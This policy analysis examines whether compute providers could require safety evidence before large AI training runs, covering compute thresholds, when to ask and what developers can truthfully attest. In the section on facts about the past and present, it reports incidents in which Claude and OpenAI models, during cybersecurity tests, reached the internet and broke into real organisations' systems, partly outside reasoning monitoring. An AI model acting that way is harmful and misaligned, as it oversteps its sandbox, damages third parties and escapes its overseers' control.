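# Safety and security evidence that compute providers could require before large AI training runs

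## What providers would ask for, and where the idea came from

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models rent the chips to build them on, in clusters of tens of thousands of specialised chips, from a small number of compute providers. These providers could refuse a very large job until the customer shows evidence of safety and security: a published safety policy, test results, a security certificate, or proof of registration with a regulator. Microsoft, itself a compute provider, proposed something close to this in 2023 as part of a wider licensing scheme. Researchers have since worked out the providers' possible role in more detail.

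### Training runs and the firms that host them

An AI model today consists largely of numbers called *model weights*, which computers adjust gradually as they process large amounts of text and other data. A *training run* is the continuous computing job, or linked series of jobs, that produces these numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so careful testing offers little protection if the developer guards its computers badly. During the run, engineers save copies of the unfinished model, called *checkpoints*, which they can test before the run ends. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Rules for large runs usually start at a *compute threshold*, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

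The company that trains the model is the *developer*. A *compute provider* is a firm that makes large clusters of AI chips available for training, whether to paying customers or to its own AI teams. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, preferred this term to "cloud company" partly because it includes firms such as Meta, which use their computing power mostly themselves. Under a narrower definition, a large technology company could escape a rule by labelling its own training as internal use.

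Few firms can host a very large run, because the clusters are expensive to build and benefit from economies of scale. Heim and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed their chips in one physical place. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from such firms and from smaller clouds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably work mostly on their parent companies' chips, and in those cases the provider and developer are the same firm.

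Compute providers and AI developers have close ties even when they are separate firms. Citing the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company had committed at least $542 billion to future computing power and infrastructure. It buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The first three have also invested in Anthropic, use its models and sell competing ones.

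### Four kinds of evidence and three grades of support

A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares a dozen or so of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They typically contain ability thresholds that would trigger new precautions, measures to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, limits on how people can use a finished model, and conditions under which the developer would halt a planned release. A framework describes the developer's intentions, so the developer can hand it over before training starts.

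*Evaluation results* are the outcomes of tests on a particular model, such as tests of whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. They are more informative about actual danger than a framework is, but they are not available for a model that does not exist yet.

A *security certificate* is an auditor's statement that a company's protections meet a named standard. A provider has a practical reason to want one from a customer, because the provider guards the building, hardware and network but sees little of the staff accounts, passwords and software that the customer controls.

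*Registration* is a developer's or model's recorded status with a public authority. It need not imply approval: a regulator may simply file the notice.

The value of each of these depends on who vouches for it. An *attestation* is a formal statement by a named party that certain facts are true, or that it has taken or will take certain steps. A *self-attestation* is a statement a developer makes about itself that nobody else has checked. *Certification* comes from an outside body that has examined the developer against a stated standard. *Verification* means checking a claim against evidence that the party making the claim does not control, as when a provider compares a developer's figures with its own records of chip use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification more loosely, as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions, which would also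 cover a certifier's statement. The narrower meaning is more useful for a provider, which has to know whether a claim has been checked against independent evidence or only vouched for.

| Evidence | Self-attested | Certified by an outsider | Verified by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | An executive signs a statement that the company follows its framework | An auditor examines whether staff follow it | The provider reads the published text and confirms that it covers the planned run |
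| Evaluation results | The developer sends its own test report | An independent laboratory runs or repeats the tests | The provider confirms that these tests ran on this model |
| Security certificate | The developer declares that it meets the standard | An auditor inspects the company and issues the certificate | The provider asks the issuer whether the certificate is genuine and current |
| Registration | The developer states that it has notified the regulator | The regulator issues a receipt, perhaps without examining anything | The provider looks up the entry in the regulator's records |

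Most of the checks in the last column verify only documents. A provider can call the issuer to confirm that a certificate exists, but that doesn't show whether the developer's staff still do what the auditor saw them doing. Evaluation results are the hardest to verify. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could not confirm that a given test had run without looking at the customer's code and data, which providers promise not to do. They hoped that a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that can prove which code ran in it without revealing the data, might eventually solve this problem.

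### From licences to proof of notification

*Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) set out Microsoft's blueprint in May 2023. A week earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress to license the most capable models. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, endorsed the request and extended it to the data centres that models run on. Developers would need a licence for a powerful model, and Smith envisaged requirements including advance notice of large training runs, a thorough risk assessment, testing by internal and external experts before release, and "multiple checkpoints along the way", by which he seems to have meant stages of review rather than saved copies of the model. The data centre would need a separate licence, based on its cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly on compliance with export controls. A developer could build its own data centre if it met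 the same standards.

The operator's duty to know its customers connects the two licences. An operator that knew its customers could help a regulator confirm that a developer held every licence it needed, and might also report any use of chips on the scale of a large training run. The public authority sets the standard and issues the licence, and the data centre checks that the developer has it.

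Elsewhere in the same blueprint, Smith suggested a much weaker requirement for companies selling AI systems to the US government for critical decisions. They should self-attest that they follow the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal buyers already accepted self-attestation for cybersecurity. Microsoft's blueprint therefore contained both the strictest and the loosest forms of the idea, for different customers. Microsoft also had an interest in the outcome. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips for OpenAI's exclusive use, and a firm with such a site would get a data-centre licence more easily than a newcomer.

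That October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) developed the part about knowing the customer. Banks must identify their clients, find out who ultimately owns them, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to put similar duties on compute providers for customers above a compute threshold. At the time, no US rule required a cloud firm to verify who was renting its AI chips. Their draft list of requirements consists mostly of company names, directors, owners, addresses and a broad statement of purpose. Towards the end, the list adds safety evidence, which providers would seek only if the voluntary promises that leading AI companies had made to the White House became mandatory. Providers would then ask for confirmation of safe-development practices and cybersecurity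 standards before granting access.

Banking was a model for this idea, and it also provides decent evidence that few organizations comply with a duty that nobody enforces. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and compliance was low. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, as did evasion by customers. This evidence bears less directly on false statements, because the banks' main failing was not filing reports.

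The checks that banks run are also expensive. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022. They expected a far lighter burden for computing, because a threshold at the level of GPT-4 would have covered only a handful of models when they wrote, all from companies that could absorb the cost. They acknowledged that a provider can collect a customer's statement of what it plans to do with the chips but will often struggle to verify it.

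Heim and colleagues put these pieces together in March 2024, with the identity checks of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as their case study. They described four roles for a provider:

- As a *securer*, it protects the weights, the training data and the infrastructure from theft and attack.
- As a *record keeper*, it holds information on who used how much computing power, much of which it already collects for billing, so that investigators can trace a model to its maker after an accident.
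- As a *verifier*, it actively checks the customer's identity and some of its claims, such as whether a job is training or everyday use of a finished model.
- As an *enforcer*, it limits or cuts off the chips when a customer breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues distinguish the role of verifier from that of enforcer, which are easily confused. A government may order a provider to cut off a customer based on intelligence the provider never saw, and a provider that discovers a breach may do no more than report it.

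Heim and colleagues propose only a limited check before training. A provider could require a developer to prove that it has notified the government of a run above the threshold before giving it access to the chips. A regulation could go further and forbid the provider to supply the chips until it receives that proof, or until the developer has the necessary approvals. Heim and colleagues also mention that providers could, without legislation, write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them. They offered these ideas to start a debate and said that the ideas were not ready to become policy as they stood.

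*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) extends the idea to international politics. The first phase of its proposed domestic regulation is a risk assessment before each frontier training run, and the second is better security. Access to advanced chips would be the incentive for companies and countries to join.

### What exists in late 2026

No law currently in force appears to require safety evidence before a large training run. In the United States, the debate has been about release, which comes after training. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's review from July, describes Executive Order 14409, under which developers may voluntarily submit a model for government cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would require developers to give the National Security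 Agency access at least 21 days before release and to enter the model in a public registry, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for withholding access. Release would not require the agency's approval. A companion bill would require data centre owners to disclose their water and electricity use, but not whose models they run. King & Spalding thought neither bill was likely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

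Anthropic's June 2026 proposal also concerns release. Quartz (2026) reported that the company asked Congress to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. A rule about training would close a gap that a rule about release leaves open. By the time a release rule applies, the weights already exist, and someone can steal them or the developer can use them internally.

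There is no well-known case of a compute provider demanding safety evidence before a training run, though standard terms change and contracts for whole data centres are mostly private. The nearest public example is a remark by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI developer xAI, leased a supercomputer with roughly 220,000 chips to Anthropic in May 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that Musk said on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. It is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. Even if it does, it would not require Anthropic to provide evidence in advance, and Musk did not say how harm would be judged or who would judge it.

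*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that either side may cancel the agreement on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends early in 2027. SpaceX could then drop Anthropic as a customer without needing a safety clause. But this would be a slow way to stop a dangerous run, since Heim and colleagues assume that a run of 10^26 operations also takes 90 days.

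### Whether a cloud firm should be the one to decide

Musk's remark illustrates the main objection to the idea. A cloud firm has no special knowledge of what makes a model dangerous, and nobody elected it to decide who may build one. Three months before the lease, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the wording of the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision". A vague safety condition lets a private provider punish a rival or extract a better price, and the customer has no appeal.

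The usual reply is that the provider only has to check documents issued by others. Heim and colleagues compare it to an airline, which must by law verify passengers' identities and deny boarding for specified violations, but does not decide who deserves a passport. A provider that asks for a regulator's receipt does not have to form its own opinion about AI. It also has less room for favouritism, because the list of required documents is the same for everyone.

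Providers can easily avoid making their own judgments about registration and security certificates, because someone else issues them. This is harder with safety frameworks and evaluation results. Developers write their own frameworks, so someone has to decide whether a framework is too thin to count, and whether a test result is alarming. A provider that doesn't judge would accept a two-page framework as readily as a serious one, while one that does judge faces the full objection to providers making such judgments. A competent outsider could certify the contents instead, provided such people exist.

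The charge that providers are ignorant is weaker than it sounds. METR's list of published frameworks includes those of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so some providers employ people whose job is to think about these dangers. The more serious problem is that these firms build models themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider in a close partnership with a developer has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reports, since both profit from fast progress. They want extra outside scrutiny in such cases, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on the partnerships. A provider that competes with its customer may instead be tempted to use the evidence against it. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus already warns that its cloud suppliers may learn things about its business that help them compete, and they would learn more from a file of unpublished test results.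 A standard list of documents from third parties limits both dangers, though a provider friendly with the developer could still neglect to check the documents.

Commercial pressure is harder to predict. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it did not depend on Anthropic, because chips were so scarce that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers." If so, a provider loses little by turning a developer away. But SpaceX was making a legal argument, and its accounts suggest that it depends on Anthropic more than it told the regulator. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A provider that relies so heavily on one developer will be reluctant to find fault with that developer's safety documents.

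Some developers may also stop renting from cloud firms. Forlini describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing power for $125.2 billion over five years. It is not obvious who the compute provider is here. A condition in a cloud firm's terms of service would not cover this arrangement, and could never have covered Google's training on its own chips. A law could cover both if it defined the provider broadly, as Heim and colleagues do.

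Anyone setting up such a requirement would first have to decide which runs it covers, when the evidence is due, and what a developer can truthfully attest about a model that does not exist yet. The provider could then check the evidence using registration with a regulator, security certificates, and whatever it can measure on its own machines. Since a run can last for months, the provider also has to decide how often to check again, and since it cannot judge everything itself, it has to decide which outsiders to trust. Self-attestation is the easiest option throughout, so it matters a lot whether unverified statements change what developers do. Finally, the provider has to decide what to do if evidence is missing, false or out of date, perhaps when a customer's run is half finished.

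## Deciding which runs must bring evidence, and when

A provider that wants evidence before large runs needs a way to recognise a large run in advance. The size of any run follows from four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

The *peak* is the speed of one chip when it never waits for data. *Utilization* is the fraction of the peak that chips achieve in practice. It is usually well under half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

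A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% utilization, performs 10^20 operations per second. A training run on it passes 10^25 operations after about 28 hours and 10^26 in under 12 days, and reaches about 7.8 × 10^26 in 90 days. Each chip equals about two and a half Nvidia H100s, the unit analysts commonly use, so the cluster equals roughly 250,000 H100s. That is large but no longer exceptional. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

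Developers rarely publish the size of their runs, so most figures for current models are outside estimates. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts one frontier model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27. The other figures below come from a list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025.

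| Model | Estimated operations | Time on the 100,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.4 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 17 days |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 53 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 58 days |
| Probably Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 150 days |

Some of these estimates are little better than guesses. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It infers some of the others from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models of known size. The provider that hosted the run could make a much more accurate estimate because it knows which chips the customer had and for how long.

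### Two ways to count, both of them ceilings

Heim and colleagues describe two estimates a provider can make. The *theoretical budget* comes from billing data. The provider adds up the peak speeds of the chips a customer has rented, then multiplies the total by the rental time and an assumed utilization. The *measured budget* (which they call empirical) comes from the hardware. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and the provider may also be able to observe traffic to memory and between machines. If it can't read the counters, it can use power consumption, which is a rougher guide because power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

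Both numbers are upper bounds for any single run, because a customer can divide a cluster among many jobs. Chip counters are more accurate than an invoice, but a high count could still come from one huge run or from fifty experiments. The theoretical budget, however, is a ceiling only if the customer's utilization is no higher than the provider assumed. If the provider assumes 40% and the customer achieves 50%, the estimate is a fifth too low. A provider that wants a firm ceiling has to assume 100%, at which the example cluster could pass 10^25 in 11 hours and 10^26 in under five days.

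A customer's total compute use can be much larger than its largest run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of operations than of spending.

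Suppose the largest run on the example cluster uses only a tenth of the 90-day budget, or 7.8 × 10^25. That is still far above a threshold of 10^25, but just below a threshold of 10^26. Under the higher threshold, the provider would have asked for evidence that the rule didn't require.

The developer can offer a second count based on the model's design. The usual approximation is six times the number of weights times the number of *tokens* (words or fragments of words) in the training data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which a model with 3.8 billion weights, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the approximation. A provider can't normally see the number of weights or tokens, but it can compare the developer's declared total with its own ceiling. If the declared total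 is higher, either the figure is wrong or part of the work happened elsewhere.

### The peak that nobody states

Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. They didn't state the peak speed they assumed, which strongly affects the estimate. An H100 can do about 989 × 10^12 operations per second on 16-bit numbers with "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip skips no calculations. At that peak, with the same duration and utilization, the run would need only about 38,000 chips. Developers can also train with less precise 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 × 10^12 operations per second for 8-bit training on the H800, a close relative of the H100.

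| Assumed peak per chip (operations per second) | Chips needed for 10^26 in 90 days at 34% |
|---|---|
| 630 × 10^12 (implied by Heim and colleagues' figures) | 60,000 |
| 989 × 10^12 (dense 16-bit) | 38,000 |
| 1,513 × 10^12 (8-bit, H800) | 25,000 |

Utilization is just as open to dispute. In another of the Commission's examples, reported by PPC Land, 370,000 hours on H100s amount to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That is 49% of the dense 16-bit peak, and more than twice as many operations per chip as Heim and colleagues assumed. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for the main phase of training. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it studied what drove the growth of training runs.

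Two honest people can estimate the size of a run from the same invoice and differ by a factor of two or more, because they assume different peak performance and utilization. If a rule gives only a number of operations, the customer will choose the assumptions that keep the estimate below the threshold. The rule should therefore fix the peak and utilization for each type of chip, or publish a table of how many chips for how many days count as a large run. This would cover some customers whose runs are actually below the threshold, but they could then show their own measurements.

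### When to ask

The example run passes 10^25 after 28 hours. No provider could read a safety framework, call an auditor and look up a registration that quickly, let alone give the customer time to fix a gap. Requiring evidence only after a run crosses the threshold would be worse. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, EU developers must notify the authorities within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold. Two weeks after crossing it, the example run would have reached about 1.3 × 10^26, thirteen times the threshold.

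Providers therefore have to make their first demand for evidence when the customer reserves the cluster. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, similarly proposes that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training, the first and traditionally largest phase of training. It points out that developers can estimate a run's size before development starts.

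Providers could attach the demand to the signing of a contract, to the handover of the cluster or to the start of the run.

The provider can most easily refuse at signing, since neither side depends on the deal yet. But large supply agreements can cover several years and many models. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a customer signs before construction begins, the largest runs may be 25 times bigger by the time it gets the chips. The provider would learn little about those runs from a safety framework dating from signing. The contract can still create the duty to supply evidence later, by listing the required documents and allowing the provider to withhold the chips until it receives them.

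Handover has the advantage that both sides know exactly when it happens, because the provider's staff have to switch on the customer's access and billing starts. But if the evidence is missing that day, an expensive cluster stands idle. Denain and Wu assume that an H800, which has the same peak speed as an H100, rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, computing power equal to the example cluster's costs roughly $9 million to $18 million a day. Everyone involved would be under pressure to let the customer start without the evidence. Handover works as a deadline if the provider asked for the evidence weeks or months earlier.

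Evidence collected at the start of the run would be the most specific, because by then the developer has settled the model's design and its test plan. But the provider doesn't control when the run starts and may not notice it. Even the developer may find it hard to name the day, because developers run experiments of increasing size before they commit to a full run, and they restart from a checkpoint when something fails. A short update at this point is reasonable, to confirm that the plan hasn't changed since the reservation, but the provider should already have asked for evidence before then.

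Heim and colleagues note that providers also rent machines on demand, for periods as short as seconds. For customers who never reserve machines, the provider has to keep a running total of compute use and ask for evidence well before that total approaches the threshold. Belfield expected any one company to carry out a frontier run only once or twice a year, so the number of full reviews should stay small if the threshold is high enough.

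### What a count of one run misses

A threshold in operations assumes that a bigger run makes a more dangerous model. This was a fair assumption when nearly all the work went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a lot of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pre-trained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's flagship models improved through this later training alone. A provider that required evidence only before a new pre-training run would not have asked for any on o1, o3 or the GPT-5 series.

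Post-training is also growing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited industry estimates that it took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute. By May 2026, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had disclosed using more compute for Composer 1.5's reinforcement learning than for pre-training the underlying model.

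The obvious fix is to count all the jobs behind a model, including the original pre-training. A provider's own totals already include reinforcement learning on its chips, and probably overstate it, since Denain and Wu assume a utilization of at most 20% for such work. The totals leave out any pre-training done elsewhere, or done by another company before it published the weights, so the provider has to rely on what the developer declares for that part.

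Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases, such as whether to include the operations one model uses to write training data for another, and whether to count the repeated stretch twice when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint. Erben and colleagues would count everything that contributes directly to the weights of the released model, with a list of exceptions. These disputes matter less for a provider than for a regulator, because they may change the total by a factor of two or so, while a customer with 100,000 chips for 90 days could reach nearly eight times 10^26 operations.

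*Distillation* is more of a problem, because a small model trained on a large model's outputs picks up much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the operations. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the EU adds the large model's operations to the small model's count. That works when a company distils its own model, but it is harder to apply when the large model belongs to a competitor who hasn't published its size. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The provider hosting such a customer would see an ordinary training job of moderate size.

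Better methods further weaken the link between training compute and capability, even without distillation. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models probably took fewer than 10^25 operations each, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan note that one of them, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. The link is also loose among the largest models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any other model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Caputo (2025) warned that if pre-training growth is ending, the consequences will be serious for rules that rely on it.

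I find no better measure in this literature, however.

Erben and colleagues likewise judge training compute the best proxy available before a model's release, because other measures are harder to know in advance or to check from outside. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would be more relevant, but it requires a model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a rule triggered by dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for them.

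Any compute threshold a rule starts with will go out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold has to rise if the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models, but it has to fall if the aim is to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, because better methods keep reducing the operations needed for a given ability. Erben and colleagues choose the first aim and would use the threshold to pick out the top 10 to 20 models. A provider could pursue that aim by setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. In Epoch AI's data, the median year had three notable models above that level, and its central projection for 2030 is 11.

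### Triggers based on the cluster or the company

A provider could avoid having to predict the run by asking for evidence from anyone who rents a cluster above a certain size. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used this kind of test for a different purpose, requiring owners to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking. (The example cluster delivers 10^20 after losses; its peak is 2.5 times as high.) A cluster with a peak of 10^20, at 40% utilization, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. To prevent clusters below the threshold from completing such a run within 90 days, the threshold would have to be about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or some 13,000 of the example chips.

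This trigger suits a provider well because the provider knows the size of the cluster before anyone uses it and doesn't need to ask what the customer intends. But it also covers customers who only run finished models for the public, and the provider would need a way to tell training from other work before exempting them. The trigger should also be based on the total a customer rents. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training over more clusters once they can't usefully lengthen their runs, and a separate limit for each cluster would encourage them to do so.

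Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace both tests with one based on the company's spending. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. Companies change more slowly than models do, so the threshold would need less revision, and nobody would have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research computing alone in 2024, would have been covered throughout the period when it was building on GPT-4o. Some dangers also have little to do with any particular run, such as an employee who sabotages internal systems or a spy who steals a new training method. A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and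 that so few firms work at the frontier that the evasion would be obvious.

They take more seriously the objection that a spending test covers too few companies. The two Chinese developers in Denain and Wu's study show how this could happen. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Those sums exclude salaries and other research costs, but they are far below $1 billion. Yet Epoch AI estimates that two of Z.ai's GLM models passed 10^25 operations. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud firms, so a provider could question it, but a company test set at $1 billion might give the provider no reason to.

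A provider sees its own invoices but not the customer's other accounts, so unless what it bills the customer exceeds the limit, it has to rely on the customer's statement or on published filings. Outside estimates can help with the largest firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for the total computing capacity of five leading developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed test, which covers everything a company does once it has trained one model above 10^26 operations. For a provider, the most workable mixed test starts with the size of the reservation, which the provider can see directly, and adds a company test for smaller jobs. A new customer reserving 100,000 chips would then have to provide evidence regardless of its history, and so would an established frontier developer running even a modest round of reinforcement learning on an old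 model.

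## What a developer can truthfully attest before the model exists

A customer that reserves 100,000 chips for a run next spring can offer evidence only from its older model, staff, documents and plan, because the new model doesn't exist yet. Each statement it signs will therefore describe the past or present, forecast something about the run, or promise future action. A provider that groups all of these as "safety evidence" may not notice that it has accepted a forecast for a requirement that called for an established fact.

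### Four classes of statement

*Facts about the past* are mostly test results for the developer's previous model and a list of earlier incidents. A statement of this kind is false if a test never ran, if it ran under different conditions, or if the list leaves something out. Developers can be wrong about their own history, even though existing records should make this the easiest class to get right. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed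 signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

If Anthropic had signed a list of incidents on 1 August, the list would have been honest but wrong. A statement about incidents is more useful if the developer also says which logs it searched, how it searched them, and up to what date.

*Facts about the present* include that the developer has published a safety framework, employs a safety team, and protects its weights to a stated level. Such a statement is false if it doesn't match the facts on the day of signing, even if the signatory believes it. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access during tests built by the firm Irregular, but neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A developer in that position could have attested in good faith that its test environments were offline, and someone would have had to try the connection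 to find the error.

A developer's statement about its current practices can also be true but misleading. Before July 2026, OpenAI used software to monitor its models' written reasoning in many large training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the cybersecurity tests during which its models got out onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI could have truthfully said "We monitor our models' reasoning" without revealing that the monitoring didn't cover these tests. An attestation about monitoring therefore has to name the activities it covers.

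Of the facts a developer can attest before training, the existence of a safety team is the least informative, because two people with no authority would count as one. The developer could instead name the person who can stop the run at any hour, and the provider could call that person to confirm this.

*Forecasts* concern what the new model will be able to do. The results of the run can prove a flat prediction wrong, but they can hardly disprove "we think this unlikely", because unlikely things happen. On the day of signing, the statement can be false only if the developer doesn't hold this view or didn't reach it in the way it describes. A developer can make a forecast more useful by giving a probability, a method and a date, so that somebody can score it later.

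*Promises* cover future conduct, such as testing at set points or pausing if a result crosses a limit. A promise is dishonest at signing if the developer doesn't mean to keep it or knows that it can't. Outsiders can tell whether the developer later kept a promise only if it includes a deadline and a trigger they can observe. A promise to "pause if appropriate" has neither, so the developer could keep training whatever the results and still claim to have kept it.

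Loose wording can undermine any of the four. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The framework was published and the model had been released, yet the two sides still disagreed about whether OpenAI had done what it promised.

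### What the frameworks contain

Most of the promises a provider could collect today are already in developers' safety frameworks, some of which they must now publish by law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, is one of the most detailed. It covers four kinds of danger: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research, especially AI research. For each, it lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry.

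For a model that could replace the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends in its industry column security at roughly "SL4", a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. In the company column, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, extended to more uses. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry column unilaterally. A provider could easily overlook this difference and record the stricter column as a description of Anthropic's security, when it is only a recommendation.

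OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, uses two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. A group of internal safety leaders recommends what to do, and OpenAI says its leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) added more practical detail, separating research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that two of the measures are training in environments without an internet connection and being able to halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction.

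| Clause | Class | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Promise | Anyone, from the dates on its website |
| Anthropic will post each new version of its policy, with the changes, by the day it takes effect | Promise | Anyone |
| Anthropic will show each unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees | Promise | Employees, or an auditor who interviews them |
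| Anthropic will hire an outsider about once a year to review whether it followed its main procedures | Promise | The reviewer, and others if Anthropic publishes the review |
| Anthropic will delay development if it is clearly ahead of competitors and can't argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Promise | Nobody outside, because the trigger is Anthropic's own view of its lead |
| OpenAI will apply safeguards during development to any model that reaches Critical | Promise | An assessor working inside the company |
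| OpenAI trains in environments without internet access | Present fact | A tester on site, and the compute provider in part, from network traffic |
| OpenAI can halt output in research jobs within 35 seconds | Present fact | A tester with a stopwatch |

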